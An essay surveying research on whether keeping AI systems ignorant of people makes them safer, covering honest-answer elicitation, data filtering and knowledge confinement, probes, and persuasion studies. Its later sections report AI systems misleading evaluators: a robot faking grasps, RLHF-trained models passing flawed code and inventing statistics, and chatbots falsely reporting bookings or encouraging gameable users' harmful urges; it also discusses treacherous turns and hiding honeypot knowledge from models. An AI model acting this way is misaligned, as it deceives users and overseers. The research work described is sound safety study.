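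In one of his examples, the system sees several days of video and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether a woman called Alice will take the train home tonight. People produce the training answers by looking at what happened. Suppose someone is going to blackmail Alice tomorrow in a way that no camera will show, and a user asks whether anyone will threaten her. The system's model of events includes the blackmail. It answers yes if it has learned to be honest, but if it has learned to predict people, it answers no, because a person checking the footage would see nothing wrong.

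Training may favour predicting what people would answer over answering honestly, because prediction may be simpler. Christiano illustrated this with invented figures, in which a full model of the world takes about a trillion bits to write down. Honest answers need another 10,000 bits for rules that translate the system's concepts into ordinary language. Predicted answers need only another 1,000, because the world model already contains people who know the language.

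Hiding people would take away this advantage. Let N₀ be the length of the world model without people, and let h be the number of extra bits the system needs to describe how people answer questions. On the same figures, the totals are

honest answers: N₀ + 10,000

predicted answers: N₀ + h + 1,000

so honesty is simpler whenever h is greater than 9,000. But h counts only what the system does not already know. Anything people have made carries some information about how they reason and which concepts they find natural, and as the system picks this up, h shrinks. Christiano thought that moderate leakage might be fine but that it would make him quite uncomfortable. He also distrusted any method that relies on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system, and Taylor et al. (2016) had earlier called such solutions unsatisfactory in the long term.

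Hiding information about people does less to remove another advantage of predicting their answers, which comes from human error. When a person marks a training question wrongly, the system gets more reward for predicting that person's answer than for answering honestly. If this happens often enough, training will push the system to learn how people make mistakes, no matter what its designers hid at the start.

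Christiano also described a case that he thinks hiding cannot fix. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, he supposes that the system and the person divide up the world differently. The person thinks in terms of cats and rooms, while the system might track small parts of objects. Write q for the question and ω for the video, s for a state of the world in the person's terms, and s′ for a state in the system's terms. The intended answer is

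Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | ω))),

where P′(s′ | ω) is what the system believes after seeing the video, and c translates from its terms into the person's. Training might instead produce

Answer(q, P(s | ω)),

where P(s | ω) is what a person would believe after seeing the same video. This rule does not need the translation c, which could be very complicated. The difference between the rules shows when a user asks whether there is a cat in the room.

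| What is happening | What the video shows | Intended answer | Answer by a person's reading of the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat is in the room | A cat | Yes | Yes |
| The room is empty and somebody has hacked the camera | A cat | No | Yes |

People who judge from the video alone will reward "yes" in both rows. Hiding facts about these people from the AI does not help, because the training examples already reveal how they interpret what they see. The designers cannot train the AI without those examples.

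Christiano also considered other solutions. Anyone could see a slightly clumsier hack, so a rule that treats the clumsy hack as a hack but the perfect one as a real cat makes a suspicious jump. He hoped to train systems to avoid such jumps but could not see how. He also admitted that his argument that the second rule was simpler felt shaky. Overall, he thought hiding information probably isn't a good way to get honest answers, and he preferred methods that would work even if the system understood people well. He could imagine returning to hiding information if everything else failed.

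### Learning without human data

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant suggest favouring lines of AI research that make human models less likely to develop, such as training in a procedurally generated world, which a program builds from rules and, usually, random numbers. They also think a project should decide early whether to model humans at all, because human modelling should be done very well if it is a good idea and avoided if it is a bad one. This reasoning counts against the behaviourist genie, a middle course that keeps crude models of humans. They concede that it is not obvious how to make good use of a system without human models, even one that is superb at proving theorems.

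AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples, but only to play Go. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, tried to improve reasoning more generally by having a language model set itself programming puzzles and then solve them. Each puzzle involves a program p, an input i and the resulting output o, so that o = p(i). The model might have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples. A Python interpreter runs the code and checks the answer. A correct solution earns 1. For setting a puzzle, the model earns

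r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1,

where s is the share of its own attempts that succeed. A puzzle that it solves twice in eight attempts is worth 0.75, and one that it always or never solves is worth nothing. The model therefore gains most from puzzles that it can only just solve.

The interpreter provides a nearly independent check on the system's work. This training raised average mathematics scores by 10.9 points in one model with seven billion parameters, and by 15.2 points in a version specialised for code. The system also beat earlier systems trained on human-chosen problems by an average of 1.8 points across mathematics and coding.

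However, the system started as a language model trained on human text, so it is not human-blind. "Zero data" refers only to the later training, and the method has no step that removes what the model had already learned about people. With one starting model, Meta's Llama 3.1, Zhao and colleagues occasionally saw reasoning that worried them. They called this an "uh-oh moment" and asked for more work on safety.

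David Silver, a central figure in the development of AlphaGo and its successors at DeepMind, wants to do without the human text too. He left to start Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, claims in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company uses no pre-training and no human data. That claim describes the method and does not establish what the resulting systems will know.

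Silver leaves out human data to make AI more capable. He sees language models as fundamentally limited because they depend on human knowledge, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. In April 2025, he and Richard Sutton, another prominent AI researcher, called for agents that keep learning from their own experience for months or years. Such an agent could start with no information about people and still acquire a human model if it works among them, because predicting people will often help it earn its reward.

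On safety, Silver told WIRED that building the technology in simulations will let researchers see how an agent behaves towards others, including lesser intelligences (*The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*). This test requires other agents in the simulation, and an agent that does well may have learned to predict them. Shah advised excluding all reasoning about agents from a human-blind system, but these simulations could give a system a lot of practice at such reasoning.

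## Can a capable AI system be kept from learning about people?

A Go program can stay almost wholly ignorant of people because the only human contribution to its training is the rules of the game. It is harder to keep a system ignorant when its task is broader. The system can learn about people from the task, its surroundings and its trainers, and a capable system might also seek out this knowledge. Researchers have become much better at keeping a chosen subject out of a language model, but they have mostly worked on hazardous science or a harmless stand-in for it. Those subjects make up a small part of human writing, while nearly all of it contains information about people.

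### Traces in the task and the world

A transit network serves people, so the data needed to design one describe people. An engineer could relabel the passengers as units of flow, but the data would still show them leaving the suburbs at eight and returning at six. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant add that abstract puzzles reveal more about people when someone has tuned them to encode a human problem. For example, a puzzle about filling a grid with colours might be a hospital's night rota with the names removed. A system that solved thousands of these puzzles might learn that no colour can fill two neighbouring squares without learning that the rule exists because nurses need sleep.

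Designers may also build human ways of thinking into a system on purpose. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that some of these might be worth copying because they work well, but that they could carry a lot of information about human preferences that is hard to separate out.

An AI system can learn about people from the state of its surroundings, even when its task contains no information about them. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical household robot whose owner, Alice, tells it to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase in its way. The robot has never seen Alice move, but it can see that the vase is intact in a room where she has been walking about. Relatively few ways of using the room would have left the vase unbroken, so the robot infers that she cares about it and walks round it.

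The method works backwards from the room to the person. Write s₀ for the room as the robot finds it, θ for how much Alice cares about things such as broken vases, and τ for a possible history of her movements. The algorithm looks for the θ that maximises

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ),

where the sum runs over every history that ends in s₀. Some invented numbers show how the evidence builds up. Suppose the robot starts out thinking it equally likely that Alice cares about the vase and that she doesn't. If she cares, she never breaks it, and if she doesn't, each crossing has an even chance of breaking it. After one crossing, an intact vase raises the probability that she cares to 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67. After ten crossings it is 1 / (1 + 0.5¹⁰), or 0.999. The longer people have lived somewhere, the more the place can reveal about them.

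In another of the simulated rooms, the robot had no instructions. It saw apples in a basket near some trees, inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, and picked more. The robot failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. She would have left that vase intact whether she cared about it or not, so the robot learned nothing from it and broke it. Untouched things can be informative if people had a reason to touch them. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a pristine carpet that leads to the same place as a paved path. The carpet's condition suggests that people have deliberately kept off it.

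These rooms were tiny grids, small enough for a computer to check every possible past. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the exhaustive search with learned models that simulate human actions backwards in time. The algorithm could reproduce a skill from a single snapshot of a simulated body performing it.

All this shows that the information is there, but not that a human-blind system would find it. Shah and his colleagues gave their robot the assumption that a roughly rational person had been acting in the room. They also gave it the exact rules by which the room changes and a hand-written list of features to consider, and they call these assumptions unrealistic. They note that without the rules, it is hard to tell whether people caused a given feature of the room. A system that was never told about Alice might treat an intact vase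 as just another object. It would need to posit something like Alice only when it tried to explain why the room looks the way it does, which a system good at science might well do.

### What the trainers give away

Garrabrant hoped people could train a system by following a strict procedure that would pass on a way of solving problems and little else. Hobson replied that there would be side channels, which carry information beyond the intended message. If the trainers were solving equations, their work might also show which mistakes people make when tired and which notation they find easy to read. Garrabrant accepted that such channels exist in theory and would be a worry in the limit. He thought the system might be able to monitor itself for them, and that a project might achieve something great before they interfered.

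Even a small leak may matter. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, describe a surprising result from Radford's earlier work on GPT-2. The model learned basic French from English training documents, a few of which quoted a sentence or so of French. French is a compact subject with regular rules, so it may be easier to learn this way than facts about people. But the amount of leaked data a model needs to learn from will probably fall as models get better at learning.

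### A system with reasons to look

A system might also seek out knowledge about people. In his conversation with Garrabrant, Shah said that STEM AI seemed lower-risk to him for a system somewhat smarter than people, but that he was "way more scared" of it when he imagined intelligence increasing without limit. The case for safety is that a system that knows nothing about people cannot carry out a treacherous turn, in which it behaves well until it can succeed in acting against its overseers. Shah mostly believed this for somewhat superhuman systems. But a far more capable system with goals of its own may want more resources, and people control the computers and the power stations. It would then have a reason to study the outside world, where it would find people and could learn about them very quickly. Shah thought one can at least hope that a system trained under close human oversight has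 learned to really try to help.

Garrabrant did not defend human-blind systems at that level. He said he definitely didn't want anyone to rely on them forever, because human values have to shape the future at some point. Shah was also content to put that problem off. They agreed that the approach could only be temporary, but neither had a good idea of how capable a system could become before the approach stopped working. Shah's argument also assumes that the system has goals, which he considered a reasonable worry but not a certainty.

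Christiano distrusts relying on hidden facts, which security engineers call "security through obscurity". Such a defence works only as long as the attacker does not know how it is set up, like a spare key under a flowerpot. Facts about people are especially bad secrets to rely on, because nobody can change them after a leak the way they can change a password.

He preferred a defence that can grow with the system. Other machine-learning systems could take part in its training, which might make the process too complex for it to reason about easily. He compared this to hiding a secret key, or giving the defender more computing power than the attacker, rather than hiding the details of the protocol.

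The objection is strongest against a system that is searching for information about people. A program that proves theorems gains nothing from knowing about its users unless its training rewards results that depend on them. Obscurity may be enough for a modest system with a narrow task, but it fails in the conditions Shah described, where the system has a reason to look for this information and the ability to interpret what it finds.

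### Taking a subject out of a language model

Language models are a harder case than theorem provers because they learn from human text. The most direct remedy is data filtering, which removes unwanted material before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used it to try to keep models from learning information related to biological weapons. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable values) from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). Their strictest filter removed every document containing two or more blocklisted terms, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9 per cent in the final phase. On questions where the model had to judge each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss of general ability.

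Rathi and Radford filtered training text token by token, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained a small classifier to mark medical tokens, then either gave the language model no training signal from those tokens or replaced them with blanks. When they used blanks, an ordinary model would have needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing to match their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, on medical text. When they dropped whole documents instead, it would have needed about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. It did slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects.

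Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better on larger models throughout the range they tested. They warn that this trend could reverse, since a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few samples that slip through the filter. Their largest model was tiny compared with today's leading systems, so the trend could reverse at any size in between.

Another approach lets the model learn the subject but keeps that knowledge in a part of the network that developers can delete. Cloud and colleagues introduced this in *Gradient Routing* (2024). They set aside some of the parameters, let training on virology terms such as "virus" and "DNA" adjust only those parameters, and set those parameters to zero after training. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues improved the method and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a model of 254 million parameters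 trained on Wikipedia. The method slowed the model's learning of general knowledge by 6 per cent.

Labelling mistakes do less harm under confinement than under filtering. If a filter misses an article on cell biology, the whole network learns from it. Shilov and colleagues found that, under confinement, unlabelled text on the unwanted subject still mainly adjusted the reserved parameters, apparently because they already held knowledge of that subject. In models of 8 million to 64 million parameters, less of this knowledge leaked into the rest of the network as model size increased.

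Both approaches make knowledge harder to restore than "unlearning", which alters a finished model to suppress what it has learned. Researchers test this by training the altered model on the missing subject and measuring how quickly the knowledge returns.

| Work | What the researchers removed, and how | Largest model | How the knowledge came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Hazardous biology, by dropping documents | 6.9 billion parameters | Substantial resistance through 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of retraining |
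| Rathi and Radford | Medicine, by blanking out tokens | 1.8 billion | Recovery took 13 times as many tokens as after unlearning |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology, by confinement | 254 million | Recovery took 92 million tokens, against 13 million after unlearning |
| *Gradient Routing* | Virology, by confinement | 0.7 billion | After retraining, prediction error was still up by 0.182 on hazardous biology and by 0.032 on general text |

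In the Wikipedia experiment, strict filtering also withstood 92 million tokens of retraining, so confinement's advantage was that it kept more of the model's knowledge of other subjects. Unlearning does badly because it seems to leave most of the knowledge in place. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of retraining, or fewer, consistently undo existing unlearning techniques.

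None of this stops a model from using information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered questions on hazardous biology well when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, blocked this, but no defence they tried worked against retraining and a supplied passage together.

### Would the same methods remove people?

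None of these teams tried to remove knowledge of people, and a hypothesis from O'Brien and colleagues suggests that the results would carry over badly to it. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small subset of documents, such as facts about science or engineering, but not for general tendencies like toxicity, which a model can show without any precise knowledge. Other researchers had found that filtering toxic text out of training data sometimes made models easier to push into bad behaviour.

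An understanding of people is mostly imprecise and comes from a wide range of documents. A blocklist for hazardous biology can contain the names of pathogens, but one for minds would have to contain "want", "think", "hope" and "because she", and dropping every document with two such terms would leave almost nothing. Filtering by token would keep more text, but a model could still learn about people from the order in which an author explains things, the examples chosen and the mistakes corrected. For example, a mathematics textbook with every pronoun blanked out still shows what its author expected students to find difficult.

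Confining knowledge of people to one part of a network raises a related problem. Shilov and colleagues could train the rest of their network on articles unrelated to biology while the reserved part was switched off. To do the same for people, developers would need a large supply of text unrelated to people, and if they had one, they could train on that alone and would not need confinement. They could instead reserve a bigger part of the network, but deleting it might also remove most of the model's command of language.

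Resistance to retraining would probably be weaker as well. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens is not very large in absolute terms, and they hope partly that the right text will be hard to obtain. The hazardous-biology collection they used was part of a project that cost over $200,000. Text about people costs almost nothing, and a few thousand novels would supply 300 million tokens. A system that works with people would also receive such text in ordinary use, because a person wrote every request it reads.

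A narrower target looks more realistic. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering out material on how researchers test and monitor AI systems, including their use of honeypots, situations set up to tempt a system into misbehaving. Like the hazardous biology, this knowledge is fairly precise and appears in relatively few documents. They expect their results to extend to it but have not tested this. A model trained this way would still understand people in general but would know less about the particular people checking its work. That might be the knowledge worth removing to keep an audit independent.

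### Looking for the part that models minds

If a language model's ability to reason about minds depended on a small, separate set of parameters, developers could delete it after training without changing the training text. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the parameters it depends on. They used stories such as one in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and does not look inside. A model with some theory of mind should say that the bag contains popcorn and that Sam believes it contains chocolate.

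For each parameter, the team estimated how sharply the model's error on such stories rises when that parameter changes. They selected the most sensitive parameters, excluded those that also mattered for predicting ordinary text, and overwrote the remaining ones with an average value. Changing as little as 0.001 per cent of the parameters made several models markedly worse at the stories, with only marginal changes in their ability to predict text. Random changes of the same kind had no such effect.

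The altered models also became worse at copying out a sequence of words, particularly a long one, and most of them did worse on a broad exam of general knowledge. These results suggest that Wu and colleagues had not found a tiny module for thinking about minds. They traced the damage to rotary position embedding, a scheme many language models use to keep track of word order. In Jamba-1.5-Mini, which could handle the stories without this scheme, they found no small set of parameters whose disturbance did comparable harm, and the model's score even went up.

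The most likely explanation is that the damage impaired the models' ability to track the order of the text. A model that can't tell which sentence came first will fail the question about Sam, along with many questions that have nothing to do with minds. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that theory of mind can be removed without harming other abilities. It does not rule the idea out either, because it looked for parameters that theory of mind needs. Other abilities might need those parameters too, even if the model represents people's beliefs somewhere more distinct.

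### How could anyone measure human modelling?

A developer who claims that a system is human-blind needs a way to check. Plain mutual information is too crude a measure, so Hobson wanted to count only the information about people that a system adds to background facts such as physics.

His amended measure also has a problem. Information theory treats everything that follows from known facts as already known. If the background facts described the physical world in enough detail to imply what people are like, no uncertainty about people would remain, and the measure would be zero even for a system that predicted people perfectly. Garrabrant wanted a concept he called "logical mutual information", which would presumably count a system's working out of such consequences, but he said that nobody yet knows what it means. Hobson thought ordinary mutual information was good enough, because a good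 deal of quantum randomness shaped human psychology, so physics alone does not determine what people are like.

Garrabrant also objected that nobody can calculate mutual information for a system of this size. Hobson suggested computable approximations, and Garrabrant thought finding the right ones was a large part of the problem. Another participant, Charlie Steiner, pointed out that the measure needs a probability distribution. A statistician can say how much a thermometer reveals about the weather because the weather varies from day to day. To measure how much a system reveals about human nature in the same way, one would have to train it repeatedly in worlds whose people were different.

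Garrabrant's more practical suggestion came from credit scoring. To find out whether a scoring system uses race, an auditor can try to predict applicants' race from the system's last layer of processing. Developers can then train the system against the auditor until the prediction fails. He wanted something like this, but much better, for a system's thoughts about humans. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a particular fact from a system's internal state. An auditor might use one to check whether a chatbot's internal state reveals the user's age or mood.

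An auditing program that tests for race is not given each applicant's race, so a correct prediction must use information from the system. General facts about people are harder to test for, because a program trained to answer questions about human nature may learn the answers itself instead of finding them in the system. Developers could prevent this by keeping the program weak, but it may then miss information that the system stores in a complicated form.

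Probes can also overstate what a model has learned. Rathi and Radford probed their filtered models and found that the models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model could, and that the remaining gap closed with size. The models did this without having learned medicine, seemingly by separating familiar material from unfamiliar, and they did poorly when the probe had to tell neurology from infectious disease. A useful probe for models of humans would need to test similarly fine distinctions, such as whether the system's internal state differs between a bored reader and a suspicious one, because a system might register that a person is present without being able to predict anything the person will do.

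The retraining experiments suggest another measure, which needs no new theory. Developers could test how much training on human text a system needs before it predicts people as well as an ordinary model does. A system that needed 300 million tokens would be further from modelling people than one that needed 13 million. Shah's scale from 0 to 10 could then be based on token counts. The measure would still miss what a system can do with information supplied in its prompt. By this measure, the models in *Deep Ignorance* were very ignorant of hazardous biology, but they could answer questions about it once they were given the right passage to read.

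## Does not knowing people stop a system from manipulating or deceiving them?

Not knowing people prevents some kinds of manipulation. A system without a model of humans cannot plan to deceive someone, because that requires predicting how the person will react. But training can also produce deceptive behaviour by reinforcing whatever pleased the people judging the system, even if the system knows nothing about them.

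### Planned and selected manipulation

Suppose a system's objective is to get its bridge design approved, and it can attach one of several messages to the drawings. To plan a manipulation, it would predict the reviewer's reaction to each message and send the one with the best expected result. Write m for a message, r for a reaction and V(r) for how well that reaction serves the objective. The system picks the m that maximises

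Σ P(r | m) V(r),

where the sum runs over the possible reactions. The term P(r | m), the chance of each reaction to a given message, is a human model. Without it, the system has no grounds for choosing flattery over a table of load figures.

Selection pressure works without this term. Imagine that the system starts by attaching messages at random, and that each round of training scales the frequency of every message by A(m), the share of reviewers who approve it. If π₀(m) is the starting frequency, then after n rounds the frequency is proportional to

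π₀(m) A(m)ⁿ.

Real training is less tidy but has the same tendency. The system never has to predict A(m), because the reviewers reveal it through their choices. If they like flattery, it becomes common in the system's output, even if the system cannot distinguish compliments from other text.

This may not count as manipulation, since nothing in the system aims to influence anybody, but the reviewer still ends up approving a bad bridge.

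### The robot hand

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the classic case, from its work with DeepMind training simulated robots on human judgements. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used a reward model, as the later GPT-2 project did. A person watches two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. From these choices, the reward model learns to score the robot's behaviour from moment to moment. If the scores in the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is

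exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

As training raises the robot's score, the person compares new clips, and the cycle repeats. In the paper's experiments, contractors took an average of three to five seconds per comparison, and people judged less than 1 per cent of what the systems did.

The trick probably arose as follows. At first the hand moves at random, and in a few clips it happens to stop in front of the object. On a flat screen, this looks more like a grasp than waving in empty space does, so the evaluator picks those clips. The reward model then scores such positions higher, and training makes the robot produce more of them. Later comparisons are often between two hovering hands, and the evaluator picks the more convincing one. None of this requires the robot to represent the camera or the person watching.

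The reward model is itself a model of humans, though an extremely limited one, and its purpose was to save people's time. If a person had scored every clip by hand, the same hovering positions would have scored highest.

Training may settle on a fake grasp because it is easier to find than a real one. Suppose that random movements cover the object ten times as often as they grasp it. The formula above then gives 10 × (approval rate of fakes / approval rate of real grasps)ⁿ fakes for each real grasp after n rounds. The table shows some invented cases.

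| How evaluators treat fakes | Fakes per real grasp after 5 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Approve them 1.2 times as often as real grasps | 25 | 383 |
| Cannot tell the difference | 10 | 10 |
| Approve them 0.8 times as often | 3.3 | 0.12 |

Evaluators who catch only a fifth of the fakes can nearly eliminate them, given enough rounds. OpenAI solved the problem in roughly this way, by adding thick white lines to the picture so that evaluators could judge depth. This gave the evaluators a better view without teaching the robot anything new about people.

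The table also shows why Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models*, worry less about repeated redesign than about training. In the first row, five rebuilds leave 25 fakes per real grasp, while 20 rounds of training leave 383. Engineers can also work out why a design failed, which a training program does not do. This helps if they remove the cause, but if they remove only the sign that revealed the flaw, the flaw will go unnoticed in the next review.

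### Programs that passed the students' tests

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training can lead a model to deceive real people in this way. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the general name for the method used on the robot. In one experiment, they trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to write programs, rewarding it whenever a program passed the two simplest tests supplied with the problem. They chose this reward to imitate human evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study, but nobody judged any programs during training.

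Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. They approved 14.3 percentage points more of the model's programs after its training than before, although the share that were correct barely changed. They accepted 47.9 per cent of the wrong programs, up from 29.6 per cent before training. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. The students therefore relied more on their own tests, which these programs tended to pass.

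This is close to what could happen with a human-blind system. The reward came only from a check with the same weaknesses as the people, not from human judgement of individual programs. The model had learned from human-written code, so the experiment does not prove that a system without that background would find the same tricks, although it would have the same incentive to find them.

A second experiment relied more heavily on skills that a human-blind system would lack. The model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether to believe it. Training the model to score highly on a predictor of human judgements raised the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent. With a predictor built from the choices of ordinary chatbot users, the share rose from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent.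 After training, the model invented convincing statistics, picked out misleading quotations and defended wrong answers more consistently. Inventing a statistic that sounds right takes some information about readers, or at least about what people write when they want to be believed.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the output was actually correct. These models got better at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong. They started with the same knowledge of people as the other models, so the difference came from the reward. This suggests that deception selected by training depends more on what is rewarded than on the system's knowledge. Correct labels take a lot of work to produce. The reading questions needed three to five people working without a time limit, and the programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each.

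The team also tried to detect the deception from inside the model. They adapted a probe that had been almost perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On their own model, it did little better than random guessing. Garrabrant hopes overseers can notice when a system starts thinking about people, but deception that arises through selection may not involve any such thinking.

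### Picking out the gullible

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what information about individual people adds. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models standing in for users.

In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as a temptation to take drugs. Some were "gameable", meaning they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the urge, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their urges while giving everyone else proper advice. It still learned to do this when gameable users were not described as gullible, so another cue that separated the groups was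 enough.

Suppose 2 per cent of users are gameable, meaning that they give +1 for encouragement and −1 for proper advice, while everyone else does the reverse. A system that cannot tell users apart gets an average rating of 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 if it encourages everybody and +0.96 if it advises everybody properly, so the majority's ratings protect the minority. A system that can tell them apart gets an average of 1 by encouraging only the gameable users, which gives it a small incentive to harm them. Being unable to tell users apart removes that incentive here, but it would protect nobody if most users rewarded bad advice.

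Not knowing people doesn't stop a system from learning tricks that work on everybody. One chatbot had to book flights or other tickets with a tool that returned an error. Users gave it poor ratings when it admitted the failure, so it learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. It needed no information about the particular user, because none of them could see the tool. Williams and colleagues point out that paid evaluators are safer than users in one respect. A model usually has no information about which evaluator will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on average.

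Filtering made some of the behaviour less obvious. When the researchers had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped falsely reporting bookings but learned to steer users away from booking instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no difference between the manipulative models and the original.

The users were simulated, and the researchers concede that some of the feedback was unrealistic. They did not measure how many real people would reward harmful advice, but they showed that a system can learn in training to identify such people if they exist and if something in the conversation distinguishes them.

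### How much does personal information help?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 19 language models could change people's minds on political issues. Nearly 77,000 adults in Britain each discussed one of 707 issues with a model, and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

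The team tried three ways of tailoring the conversation to the person. They put the participant's initial opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, trained models on conversations that came with personal details such as age and political party, or used those details to choose between possible replies. On average, personalisation increased the shift in opinion by 0.43 percentage points, and no single method added more than 1. The average gain was about a twentieth of the 8.34-point shift produced by models given only a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

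Other changes had larger effects:

| Change | Points added | Knowledge of people it requires in the system |
|---|---|---|
| Personalisation, all methods | 0.43 | Facts about the individual |
| Choosing replies with a predictor of persuasion, in open models | 2.32 | How people in general respond |
| An instruction to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 | None specifically, since the experimenters chose the strategy |
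| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.59 | No separate measurement |

The predictor is the clearest example of a general model of humans. The team trained it on more than 56,000 conversations to estimate how much each reply would change someone's mind, then had it choose from at least 12 candidate replies. It raised one small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9. It added only 0.63 points on average for commercial models, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike.

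Hiding each user's age, politics and opinions from a system therefore removes little of its average persuasive power if it can still learn how people in general respond. Withholding that general knowledge would probably remove more. But the instruction to supply facts added about as much persuasive power as the predictor did in open models, and a system can follow it without knowing why facts persuade. Instructions that drew more on psychology, such as one to reframe the issue in moral terms, made the model less persuasive than simply asking it to be persuasive.

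An average can also hide the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found. If personalisation moved 2 per cent of people by 20 points and nobody else, the average gain would be 0.4 points, almost exactly what Hackenburg and colleagues measured. There is no evidence that this happened, but the small average is a weak reason to trust a system with personal information. The conversations also lasted only nine minutes on average, and a system that had interacted with someone for years might have much more information to use.

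### Persuasion by quantity

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later series of experiments that show why facts matter so much. The experiments compared AI systems with several groups of people, including elite debaters who had researched the issues and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI systems shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

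The AI systems' speed and the length of their replies accounted for much of the difference. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across the human and AI groups in the first two studies.

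Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and the share of claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had made things up. A system could therefore mislead people with many plausible errors, without a plan to deceive them and without their noticing.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer several possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. One is that a long list is more likely to include the argument a particular listener is most receptive to. If so, making many claims can substitute for information about the listener. Suppose each person responds to exactly one of 50 arguments. A system that can identify that argument needs to present only that one. Without that information, a system that presents 37 arguments at random will include the right one 74 per cent of the time, and one that presents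 12 will include it 24 per cent of the time.

The transport designer's reviewers face a version of this problem if a human-blind system sends them hundreds of pages of supporting measurements. They can check only some of the pages, and the volume alone may persuade them. None of the experiments tested a human-blind system. All the models had learned from human text, which may have helped them choose claims that sound convincing.

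The AI systems' effect on opinion fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. This is reassuring about lasting beliefs, but less so about decisions people make only once, such as a reviewer's approval of a transit network. In another experiment, an AI system persuaded participants to give an average of 14.7 pence more from a £1 bonus than professional fundraisers did. About four and a half months later, its effect on a new donation decision was undetectable, but the charity had already received the first donations.

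### Which forms does ignorance block?

Planned manipulation does not require bad intentions. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, prove that even an assistant that fully shares a person's goals can have reasons to limit what she sees. It might hide information to signal something else it has observed, to learn her preferences from what she chooses without that information, or because she makes worse choices when she sees everything.

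All of these reasons depend on how the person will respond, so an assistant with no human model could not work them out. Selection during training could still produce the same behaviour. If users choose badly from long menus and training rewards good outcomes, training will favour an assistant that shows short menus, whether or not the assistant represents the users' mistakes.

Emmons and colleagues also show that a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs, though with less certainty. An evaluator who knows that the robot tends to cover objects can stop counting a covered object as evidence of a grasp. This defence works whether or not the system knows about people, but somebody has to discover the behaviour first.

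| Form of manipulation | What it requires | Effect of having no human model |
|---|---|---|
| A plan built around one person | Predictions about that person | Blocks it |
| A plan that exploits common human weaknesses | Predictions about people in general | Blocks it, but hiding personal data alone does not |
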